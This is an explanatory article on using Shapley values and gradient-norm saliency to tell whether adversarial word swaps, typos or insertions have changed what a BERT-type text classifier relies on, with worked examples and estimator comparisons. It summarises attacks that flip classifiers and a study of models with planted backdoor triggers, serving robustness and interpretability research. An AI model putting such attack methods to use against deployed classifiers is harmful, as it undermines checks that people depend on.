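# Using Shapley values and gradient saliency to tell whether an adversarial input has changed what a neural classifier relies on

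## What does it mean for an attack to change what a classifier relies on?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or business or sport for a news story. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples, and companies now use them for work where mistakes matter. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a bank that wants a classifier to check its chatbot's replies for anything that might count as financial advice.

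Replacing a word or two, or mistyping one, can often flip a neural classifier's answer, even though a human reader would take the text to mean much the same as before. To find out what went wrong, researchers often score each word for its part in the prediction, then compare the scores before and after the edit. One such score, the Shapley value, averages a word's effect on the output over many partial versions of the text. Another, gradient-norm saliency, measures how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the word. If the highest score moves from "dreadful" to "Tuesday", the edit may have changed what the classifier relies on. But an answer can flip in several ways, and only one of them is plainly a change of reliance.

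### From text to class

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a 2018 language model that much of this research tests, keeps common words whole and breaks up the rest. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "robustness", which becomes "robust" plus "ness". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The network's layers combine these vectors, so the result at each position depends on the surrounding words. A final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the model chooses the class with the highest logit.

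Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, print a worked case. A film review begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and goes on to call the film a sick joke. The classifier gives the negative class a logit of 3.44 and the positive class −3.46. To turn logits into probabilities, one exponentiates them and divides by the sum:

$$p(\text{negative}) = \frac{e^{3.44}}{e^{3.44} + e^{-3.46}} \approx 0.999$$

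With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. Here the negative class has a lead of about 6.9, which is a lot.

### Edits that flip the answer

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately edited to make the model err, while keeping its meaning to a person nearly the same. In the attacked version of the review, "worst" has become "tough" and "sick" has become "silly". The logits are now −1.85 for negative and 2.17 for positive, so the classifier classifies the review as positive with a probability of about 98%. A person would find "absolutely the tough trash I have ever seen" odd English but would be unlikely to read it as praise.

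Manna and Sett (2024) define adversarial text formally in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, an edited text $x'$ is adversarial if $S(x, x') \geq \theta$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, where $S$ measures similarity and $\theta$ is a threshold that the researcher picks. Most attacks on text misspell a word, replace a word with a synonym, insert or remove words, or paraphrase a whole sentence.

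Small edits can greatly reduce the accuracy of BERT-type classifiers. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, cut a BERT model's accuracy on film reviews from 84% to about 20% by replacing roughly a fifth of the words. Often, changing one word is enough. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that 17% to 67% of the successful outputs of three existing attacks, depending on the attack and the dataset, differed from the original by a single word. Newer models can be much harder to fool by rewording the text, but other attacks may still work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, report that synonyms and paraphrases flipped at most 9.1% of a recent decision model's correct answers, while an inserted piece of bad reasoning flipped 77.2%.

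The weak part of the definition is "nearly the same meaning". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the edits made by two leading synonym attacks preserved meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, on a scale where 4 means "agree". In one example, an attack changed a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and its "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". A classifier that changes its prediction on that sentence is arguably correct. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints to match human judgement, one attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. This matters for any study of shifted reliance because a model *should* respond to changed words when they change the meaning.

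### Reliance and attribution

A classifier relies on a token to the extent that changing or removing the token would change its output. One can check this by running the model again on the altered input. Mosca and colleagues did so by replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word token. In the original review, replacing "worst" cuts the negative lead from 6.89 to 3.43, but replacing "sick" only cuts it to 6.76. So the classifier relies heavily on "worst" and hardly at all on "sick", although it still classifies the review as negative without "worst".

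An attribution is a score for each token's part in one prediction, and it serves as an estimate of reliance. We can measure the effect of any one counterfactual directly, but there are far too many to measure them all. A text of 20 tokens has over a million versions with some subset of the tokens missing, and words act in combination, so the effect of removing one depends on which others remain. An attribution method reduces all this to one number per token, and methods differ in how they do it.

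Attributions can also fail to identify what a model relies on. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a study of models with planted triggers, first examines a model trained to output a chosen class whenever the text begins with the token "cf". The attributions correctly concentrate on "cf". In a second model, the trigger is the length of the input, which doesn't correspond to any particular word. The attributions spread over the region around the critical length, which hints at the cause but doesn't identify it. The study therefore treats attributions as correlational and follows them with controlled interventions.

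The word "attention" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. People sometimes use it for reliance, which concerns only how the output depends on the input. It is also the name of a mechanism inside transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. The mechanism's weights set how much each position in the network draws on every other position. These weights are intermediate quantities, and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found them only a noisy guide to what matters for the output.

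### Three ways for an answer to flip

Manna and Sett argue that because the model gives different outputs for the original and attacked texts, its reasoning on the two is "bound to differ", so a good attribution method should give them different scores. The reasoning must differ in one sense, because different outputs require different values somewhere earlier in the computation. But that doesn't mean the output depends on different *tokens*. There are at least three possibilities.

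After an attack, a classifier's output may depend on tokens that mattered little before or weren't in the input. Xu and colleagues noticed that inserting the word "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news. If that word outweighs all the business vocabulary in an article, the classifier has shifted to relying on it.

The most direct evidence that small edits can change what a classifier relies on comes from an experiment by Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They built a two-stage sentiment classifier. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second sees only those words, so the answer can depend only on them. They then searched for synonym edits that would change the selection but not the answer. With 10% of the words edited, the new selection had no words in common with the original for 31.8%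 of the test sentences, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% edited, the figure was 50.5%. These rates don't carry over to ordinary attacks on ordinary classifiers, because Ju and colleagues searched specifically for such cases and used a model of unusual design. But the experiment does show that what a classifier relies on can change completely while its answer stays the same.

A second possibility is misreading, in which the output depends on the same position as before but the new token there pushes it the other way. The clearest cases are misspellings, such as Sun and colleagues' example of "inspire" mistyped as "inspird", which BERT splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", whose pieces "nat", "ue" and "e" have embeddings that don't combine into anything like the embedding of "nature". The position hasn't become less important.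 Sun and colleagues did the most damage by mistyping words to which the model was already sensitive. One typo in the most sensitive word of each sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the least sensitive word cut it only to 91.7%. Synonyms may be misread too. According to *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), the words that attacks insert are consistently rarer in the training data than the words they replace, so the model has had less chance to learn what they mean. Whether a misreading counts as a shift of reliance depends partly on whether one counts by position, which shows no shift, or by token, which always shows one because the old token is gone.

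An attack can also flip the class while leaving each word's contribution almost unchanged. Suppose the words of a mixed review contribute 2.0 in total to the negative class and 1.9 to the positive class, and a synonym takes 0.2 off the negative side. The review is now positive by 0.1, but only because the original was so close to the decision boundary. Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly, but the same thing can happen in them. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) measures this closeness as the largest distance one can move a text's embeddings in any direction without changing the class. If that safe radius is small, a slight change can be enough to flip the text's class.

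Tipped balances may be fairly common among successful attacks, because many attack programs stop as soon as the class changes. The search used by Singh and colleagues shrinks the gap between the two class scores and ends once it finds a text that the model misclassifies. To exclude inputs that only just change the class, Manna and Sett keep only adversarial inputs that the model misclassifies with at least 70% confidence. For two classes, this corresponds to a lead of about 0.85, which rules out the toy case above but not a somewhat larger version of it.

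These three possibilities are harder to tell apart than one might expect, because if an attacker changes a single word, changing it back always restores the old answer in all three cases. The new answer's dependence on the edited word is therefore no evidence of a shift. One has to look at how far the logits move and at what happens to the unedited words.

The "tough trash" review allows such a comparison. The table shows how much of the winning class's lead disappears when the unknown-word token replaces the word at each of four positions, calculated from the logits that Mosca and colleagues report. The negative class leads by 6.89 in the original review, and the positive class leads by 4.02 in the attacked version.

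| Word in the original | Lead lost without it | Word in the attacked version | Lead lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst | 3.46 | tough | 7.66 |
| sick | 0.13 | silly | 6.77 |
| absolutely | 0.03 | absolutely | 3.23 |
| realized | 0.00 | realized | 1.59 |

The change from "worst" to "tough" looks like a misreading, since the position mattered before and still matters, but with the opposite effect. "Sick" and "silly" look like a shift, because a position that carried almost no weight has become decisive. "Absolutely", which the attacker never touched, has also gone from irrelevant to important. This could be described as another shift, or as a sign that the positive verdict is fragile and almost any change to the input would overturn it, as the figure for "realized" suggests. Both descriptions are correct under the counterfactual definition, but neither justifies claiming that the model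 now treats "absolutely" as praise.

The same logits show that testing words one at a time can mislead. The review is negative by 3.64 with "tough" blanked out and "silly" in place, and by 3.43 with "worst" blanked out and "sick" in place. If those two substitutions are the attacker's only edits, then "silly" does nothing for the positive class by itself, and its apparent importance depends entirely on the presence of "tough".

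We also can't tell from the output alone which kind of flip has occurred. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the input of several language models in six different ways and found that disturbances with similar effects on the generated text could have quite different effects inside the model. These models generate text rather than classify it, so the finding supports the claim about classifiers by analogy.

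### Diagnosis and detection

Attributions have two practical uses against attacks, and each requires something different from the scores. The first is diagnosis, in which one has both the original and the edited text, knows that the answer flipped, and wants to know why. In an early example, *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used attributions to find the question words that a question-answering model relied on most. It examined attacks that add a misleading sentence to the passage. When the added sentence contained none of those words, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% when it contained at least one. Diagnosis should identify the kind of flip because different kinds need different repairs. A misspelling that breaks a word into meaningless pieces calls for better handling of spelling, while a classifier in which "online" overrides everything else has learned something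 wrong about the task.

Detection starts with a single text that may or may not have been attacked. Mosca and colleagues built their word-by-word test for this purpose. They trained a second classifier to tell attacked texts from ordinary ones by how the first classifier's output changes when each word is removed. Such a detector can work as long as the scores of attacked texts differ reliably from those of ordinary texts, even if the scores measure reliance poorly and the detector can't identify what the model relies on. A tipped balance is the hardest change to detect this way because almost every word has the same effect as before.

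## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among tokens?

When Mosca and colleagues blanked out one word at a time, "silly" seemed decisive in the "tough trash" review, but only because "tough" was there too. The Shapley value accounts for such combinations by measuring a token's effect alongside every possible set of other tokens and averaging the results. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If we know the profit for every possible set of employees, we can pay each person the average amount their arrival adds to it.

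### The game and the formula

For a classifier, the players are the $n$ tokens of a text, which form the set $N$. A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output for the explained class when only the tokens in the subset $S$ are present. So $v(N)$ is the output on the whole text, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output when every token is absent. The output can be a logit or a probability, but these define different games and generally give different scores. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

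$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is token $i$'s marginal contribution, the change in output when it is added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ when tokens are added in random order, because $|S|!$ orderings of the tokens before $i$ can be combined with $(n-|S|-1)!$ orderings of those after it, out of $n!$ possible orders.

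These weights give every size of $S$ the same total weight, $1/n$. In a text of 20 tokens, the effect of removing one token from the full text therefore gets a twentieth of the weight in that token's score. The effect of adding the token to an otherwise empty text gets another twentieth, and the effects of adding it to each of the 92,378 possible sets of ten other tokens share another twentieth. Mosca and colleagues' word-by-word test measures only the effect of removing a token from the full text.

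A classifier might give the positive class a score of −2 for the text "not good", 2 for "good" alone, −1 for "not" alone and 0 when both words are absent. The two words can be added in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −1 − 0 = −1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.5 | 0.5 |

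The two values add up to −2, which is the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one. Removing one word at a time from the full text would instead give −4 for "not" and −1 for "good", which add up to −5 and count the interaction between the words twice.

Although "good" has a Shapley value of 0.5, it *lowers* the positive score by 1 in the full text, because "not good" scores lower than "not". The Shapley value is positive only because the average includes the effect of "good" on its own. A Shapley value averages a token's effect across many partial texts, so even its sign can differ from that of the token's effect in the full text.

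### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other way of dividing the output satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The first is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three more:

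- **Symmetry.** Two tokens that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy.** A token that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If one adds two games together, each token's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two.

Completeness is useful for studying attacks because it links the total change in Shapley values to the change in the classifier's output. In the "tough trash" review, the negative class led by 6.89 before the attack and trailed by 4.02 after it. If both texts have the same baseline output, the sum of the Shapley values for that lead must fall by 10.91, however the fall is spread over the words.

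*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, derives the same formula from different conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. Similarly, if a clean text and its attacked version have the same number of tokens, an untouched word's Shapley value can fall only if its marginal contribution falls for at least one subset of the other tokens. But that subset may be a fragment that no reader would submit to the classifier.

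Chen and colleagues stress that the axioms apply to a game, and a classifier becomes a game only once someone defines $v$. Two analysts who define $v$ differently can both satisfy every axiom and still give the same word different scores. Some later proofs show that even exact Shapley values can mislead about which features matter.

### What it means to remove a token

Most classifiers have no way to represent an absent token, so its absence has to be simulated. One method is to delete the token, which shortens the text. Another is to replace it with a fixed placeholder. SHAP, the library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, by default uses the model's mask token if it has one and an ellipsis if it doesn't, and it can merge a run of masked tokens into a single mask. A third method is to fill the position with many different tokens and average the outputs.

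Each choice defines a different game. Suppose our classifier gave a score of 1, instead of 0, to the version of "not good" with both words missing, but scored every text containing a real word as before. The value of "not" would become −3 and the value of "good" would become 0, so "good" would no longer seem to matter. A neutral baseline would avoid the problem, but Chen and colleagues point out that one may not exist.

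Averaging over replacements avoids the choice of a single baseline but requires choosing where the replacements come from. Marginal Shapley values draw them from other texts regardless of the words that remain, while conditional Shapley values draw them from texts consistent with those words. The two methods can give different results when words predict each other. For example, if a classifier responds to "Angeles" and ignores "Los", marginal values give "Los" no credit, but conditional values give it some because seeing "Los" makes "Angeles" likely, which changes the expected output. Chen and colleagues report a real case outside text, in which conditional values gave high importance to body mass index in a mortality model that didn't use it as an input.

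Conditional values can therefore show what information a word carries, but they are a poor measure of how much the classifier relies on it. Marginal values measure this better, although computing them involves running the classifier on implausible texts.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a player, and misspellings make this choice important. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of a feature changes the conditional Shapley values of the *other* features, even if the model's outputs on all real data stay the same. Suppose the tokenizer splits "good" into two pieces, and the presence of either piece always implies the other. By their formula, "not" then gets −3 instead of −2.5, and the pieces get 0.5 each. If the analyst deletes tokens instead, and either piece is useless without the other, "not" gets −2 and the pieces get 0. The text and the classifier's prediction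 are the same in all these cases. A typo that breaks one token into three can therefore shift the scores of words the attacker never touched, because there are more players. Treating all the pieces of a word as one player removes this artefact.

### Outputs on masked text

Most classifiers see nothing like a half-masked review in training, so there is little reason to trust their outputs on one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) considers the extreme case of a BERT model that has learned to classify the sentiment of single words. Every attribution compares the word's score with the score of a lone mask token, which the model never saw while learning the task. The mask token's score depends largely on the model's initial state and the random seed of its training, so the attribution does too.

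They also compared five ways of removing tokens, using BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. It fell least with mask tokens and with a method that stops the network from using the removed positions. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over replacements from a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, which is surprising, since it produces the most natural text. But accuracy is an imperfect test of strangeness, because a natural replacement can change what a sentence means, and then a different answer may be right.

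As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on masked copies of its training texts. This made their models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and lowered their accuracy on ordinary ones by only 0.7 points. The method helps someone building a new classifier, but it is less helpful for investigating an attack on an existing one, because retraining produces a different model that may not fail in the same way.

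Two more recent methods correct the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that removing features often badly damages a model's calibration. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual correction, which divides all logits by one number (the temperature) chosen on intact inputs, can make calibration worse. For one image classifier, the largest calibration error was 0.26 without this correction and 0.31 with it, where 0 is perfect. Their method, ReCalX, uses a different temperature depending on what fraction of the input is missing, and it cut the error to 0.008. It also made the explanations of image classifiers more stable under tiny changes to the input.

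Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX only on images and tables, so we don't know how large the gain would be for text. The case for ReCalX rests on these experiments, because its theoretical guarantee is too loose to add support. The guarantee bounds the mean squared difference between the actual explanation and the one a perfectly calibrated model would give. At 95% confidence, one term of the bound is already about 4.9, but two sets of Shapley values for a probability can never differ by more than 4 on this measure.

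Changing the temperature also can't correct a systematic lean towards one class, since dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is highest. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study this lean, known as missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Suppose every masked token lowers the positive score by 0.5. Because Shapley values are additive, every real token's value then rises by 0.5 just because it isn't a mask, and the values in our example become −2 for "not" and 1 for "good". In a long review, this could make dozens of irrelevant words look mildly positive.

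Sridhar and colleagues correct this bias with a small linear transformation of the logits, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions on the intact inputs. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the exam questions, the language model Llama-3.1-8B answered with some words replaced by a placeholder. Unlike ReCalX, the correction can change the predicted class. The resulting Shapley values describe the classifier and its correction together, so anyone explaining a flipped answer should check that the corrected model still makes the same mistake.

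### Approximating the value

An exact calculation needs the output on all $2^n$ subsets. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a BERT classifier on a fast graphics processor took about 123 seconds to process 8,000 masked versions of a text. At that rate, a text of 20 tokens would take four and a half hours and a text of 40 tokens more than 500 years. Grouping tokens into sentences reduces the number of subsets, to only 1,024 for a review of ten sentences. But sentence scores can't show which word mattered, so researchers usually approximate the token scores.

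**Permutation sampling** estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. It draws a random order of the tokens, starts with every token absent, restores them one by one in that order, and records how much each changes the output. It repeats this with new orders and averages the results. Each order needs about $n$ runs of the model and gives one measurement per token. The measurements within an order add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the averages also satisfy completeness. The method requires no assumptions about the model and is right on average, but any finite sample leaves random error. Pairing each order with its reverse is a simple way to reduce this error. For "not good", one such pair gives the exact answer because it covers both possible orders.

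**KernelSHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the additive scores that best reproduce the model's outputs on partial texts:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} w(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The empty text and the full text get infinite weight, so the scores must fit both exactly, which guarantees completeness. When the fit uses these weights and includes every subset, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. In "not good", the scores must add up to −2 while coming as close as possible to −1 for "not" alone and 2 for "good" alone. The closest fit is −2.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", which misses each single-word score by 1.5. Additive scores can't match all these values exactly because the words interact.

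In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of subsets, without assuming that the classifier is additive. The original version treats features as independent when it fills in the missing ones, so it estimates marginal values, although Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as conditional ones.

**Partition SHAP** reduces the number of subsets by arranging the tokens in a tree, for example by splitting a text into clauses, then phrases, then words. It divides the credit between the two largest groups, then divides each group's share between its subgroups, and so on. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. For "film not good", with "not good" as a group, four of the six orders qualify. According to SHAP's documentation, the number of runs for an exact calculation with a balanced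 tree grows with the square of the number of tokens.

The method assumes the tokens are grouped sensibly. If the number of model evaluations is limited, it may stop early and give a whole phrase one score, which SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes as reasonable for text. A single score of −2 for "not good" is arguably more informative than −2.5 and 0.5. But the library groups the tokens of each text separately, so if an attack changes the grouping, some of the difference in scores may come from the new grouping.

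**DeepSHAP** uses the network's internal computations. It runs the model on the actual input and on a baseline input, and compares the values at every step. For each simple component, such as a unit with one input, it calculates the Shapley values directly and divides them by the change in the component's inputs. This gives multipliers, each roughly the change in output per unit of change in an input. DeepSHAP combines the multipliers backwards through the layers, as the chain rule combines derivatives, then multiplies the result by the difference between the actual input and the baseline. For text, the inputs are the numbers in the token embeddings, so one adds up the results for each token.

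The computation DeepSHAP needs is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of baselines. To keep it this low, DeepSHAP assumes that input features are independent and that multipliers from separate components combine as they would in a linear model. Chen and colleagues classify its estimates as biased. The linear assumption seems especially doubtful for transformers, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. DeepSHAP involves no sampling once the baselines are fixed, so repeated runs give identical estimates, which may still be inaccurate.

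### How much the estimates vary

Yang and colleagues measured the random error of the sampling methods on text. They explained the predictions of BERT classifiers on 500 restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs, repeating each calculation with five random seeds so that only the sample changed between runs. The table gives the average rank correlation between two runs, where 1 means the same order of tokens and 0 means no relation, and the number of tokens that appear in both runs' top five.

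| Estimator | Reviews: correlation | Reviews: shared top 5 | Reviews: seconds per text | Pairs: correlation | Pairs: shared top 5 | Pairs: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
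| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

The first three KernelSHAP settings are the ones Yang and colleagues found to be typical in earlier research. At 200 subsets, two runs on the *same* review share about one of their five top words. So if an analyst runs KernelSHAP once on a clean review and once on its attacked version, an almost complete change in the top words is no evidence that the attack had an effect. Mindful Modeler's practical guide *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* says that Shapley values for a language model take at least a couple of hundred calls. That is far too few to rank the tokens of a long text.

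This happens partly because a regression on 25 subsets can't determine separate scores for 100 tokens. Yang and colleagues also point out that a few short phrases often decide the class, and a small sample of subsets may never include them intact. Both problems get worse as texts get longer, but Yang and colleagues saw stability degrade even at 20 tokens.

Which method looks most stable also depends on how agreement is measured. On reviews, permutation sampling gives the most stable overall ranking, but its top five tokens are slightly less stable than those of KernelSHAP with 8,000 subsets. The average squared difference between scores is less informative than either ranking measure, because it rounded to zero for KernelSHAP with 25 subsets even though the rankings were almost unrelated.

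Yang and colleagues propose doing most of the computation in advance. They computed scores for thousands of texts with permutation sampling, using 25 orders per text, and trained a second BERT model to predict each token's score directly from the text. This amortized estimator takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same answer once trained, though two estimators trained with different seeds correlate at only about 0.76. Its correlation with the sampled scores was 0.61 on reviews and 0.42 on sentence pairs, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 for KernelSHAP with 200 subsets. However, sampling just three random orders on reviews, or two on sentence pairs, does about as well as the estimator. Starting from its predictions and sampling five orders raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.57, barely above the 0.69 and 0.55 from five orders alone.

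The amortized estimator has a more basic weakness on attacked texts, because it never runs the classifier on the text it is explaining. It learns which words usually matter, so it will probably still credit "dreadful" in a text where the classifier has started to respond to something else. Yang and colleagues warn that it may miss the importance of rare words, which synonym attacks tend to insert.

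## What does gradient-norm saliency measure?

Gradient-norm saliency measures how quickly the classifier's output would change if the numbers in a token's embedding moved slightly. A high score means that the output is sensitive to the token, but doesn't show whether the token supports the answer. The method needs only the original text, whereas Shapley values require running the classifier hundreds or thousands of times, mostly on texts with words missing.

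### From a gradient to a score

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $S$ the classifier's output for the explained class. The gradient $g_i = \partial S / \partial x_i$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. In the standard version of BERT, that makes 768 slopes per token. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, an early study of this kind on text, used these slopes to approximate a complicated network by a linear function near one input. If the embedding moves by a small amount $\delta$, then

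$$S(x_i + \delta) \approx S(x_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

where the dot product multiplies each slope by the change in the corresponding number and adds up the results.

Ranking the tokens requires reducing each gradient to a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. The L2 norm is the length of the gradient, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The mean averages the slopes with their signs intact. These can rank tokens differently, as three made-up gradients show.

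| Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| (5, −5) | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |

The L2 norm has the clearest meaning. If the embedding can move a tiny distance in any direction, the largest change in the output is that distance times the L2 norm. If each number in the embedding can instead move up or down by the same tiny amount, the largest change is that amount times the L1 norm. The mean is harder to justify because it corresponds to raising all the numbers together, and no edit to a text does that. Slopes of opposite sign also cancel, so the mean gives the last token in the table a score of zero although both norms rank it first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) found that the mean did poorly at locating tokens a classifier was known to rely on, while the choice between L1 and L2 hardly mattered.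 Some later work still uses the mean, including *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for detecting attacked texts.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, describe a typical procedure for BERT. They run the classifier on the token embeddings, backpropagate to get the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each token's embedding, and take the L2 norm of each gradient. When a word consists of several tokens, they give it the highest of its tokens' scores. Taking the maximum is sensible for misspelled words, because adding the scores would triple a word's saliency if a typo split it into three tokens with equal norms.

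### Sensitivity and contribution

A simple classifier shows what the norm leaves out. It adds up the token embeddings, multiplies the two numbers in the total by the weights 3 and 4, and adds the results to get a score. A score above zero means the positive class. A token with embedding (1, 0) contributes 3, and a token with embedding (0, −1) contributes −4, so a text with just these two tokens scores −1 and is classified as negative.

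The gradient is (3, 4) for both tokens because the slopes of a linear function are its weights. Both tokens therefore have a gradient norm of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, although they change the output in opposite directions and by different amounts.

Suppose an attacker replaces the second token with a synonym whose embedding is (0, −0.5). The synonym contributes −2, so the text scores 1 and the class flips to positive. Both gradient norms are still 5, and they would be 5 for any other replacement, even one that contributed 800 and outweighed the rest of the text. Comparing saliency before and after an attack would therefore never show a change for this classifier.

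*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) describes gradients as completely faithful when the model is linear. That is true of the gradient itself, which can be combined with the old and new embeddings to calculate the exact effect of any substitution. The norm is less informative because it discards the gradient's direction and does not include the token's embedding.

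Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same distinction with money in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Someone's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If they put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. But their capital is more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra dollar would add $10 rather than $1.05. Ancona and colleagues argue that an explanation should usually report contributions, while sensitivities are suited to finding small changes that disrupt the output. On that view, gradient-norm saliency is better at showing where a classifier is vulnerable than at explaining why it gave its answer.

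Neural networks aren't linear, so their gradients differ from token to token and can change when an attacker edits a word. But the gradient's norm still measures sensitivity. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues show, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from the L2 norm and the lowest from a method that estimates contributions. A developer checking whether the classifier had learned to associate the name with a sentiment could cite either score.

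Li and colleagues found a case where the words with the highest saliency were apparently not the ones that decided the classification. They gave a simple recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Saliency was high for the second clause and low for the first. Yet the network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. The negative classification must have come from the first clause. Li and colleagues saw this as a limitation of first derivatives, which may be too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear model.

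### Logits, probabilities and saturation

The output $S$ can be a logit or a probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation between the two gradients. With two classes, it simplifies to

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\,(1-p_c)\,\nabla (z_c - z_o)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the explained class, $z_c$ is its logit and $z_o$ is the logit of the other class. So the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the explained class's lead, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the classifier's confidence. The factor is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely, 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. As confidence approaches 100%, the gradient approaches zero for every token. This is one form of saturation: the output is so close to its limit that small changes to the input barely move it.

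This can badly distort a comparison between a clean text and an attacked one. In the "tough trash" review, the negative class led by 6.89 before the attack, so the factor was about 0.001. The positive class led by 4.02 afterwards, so the factor was about 0.017. Even if the slopes of the lead hadn't changed, the probability-based saliency of every word would have risen 17-fold because the classifier was less confident. The factor doesn't change the ranking of words within each text, because it is the same for all of them.

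Logits avoid this problem, but their gradients can change even when the classifier's probabilities don't. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the input. Suppose the simple linear classifier from before uses its score as the positive logit and zero as the negative one. If we add ten times the first number of the first token's embedding to both logits, the probabilities stay the same for every text, but the first token's gradient for the positive logit becomes (13, 4). Its norm rises from 5 to 13.6, while the second token's norm is still 5.

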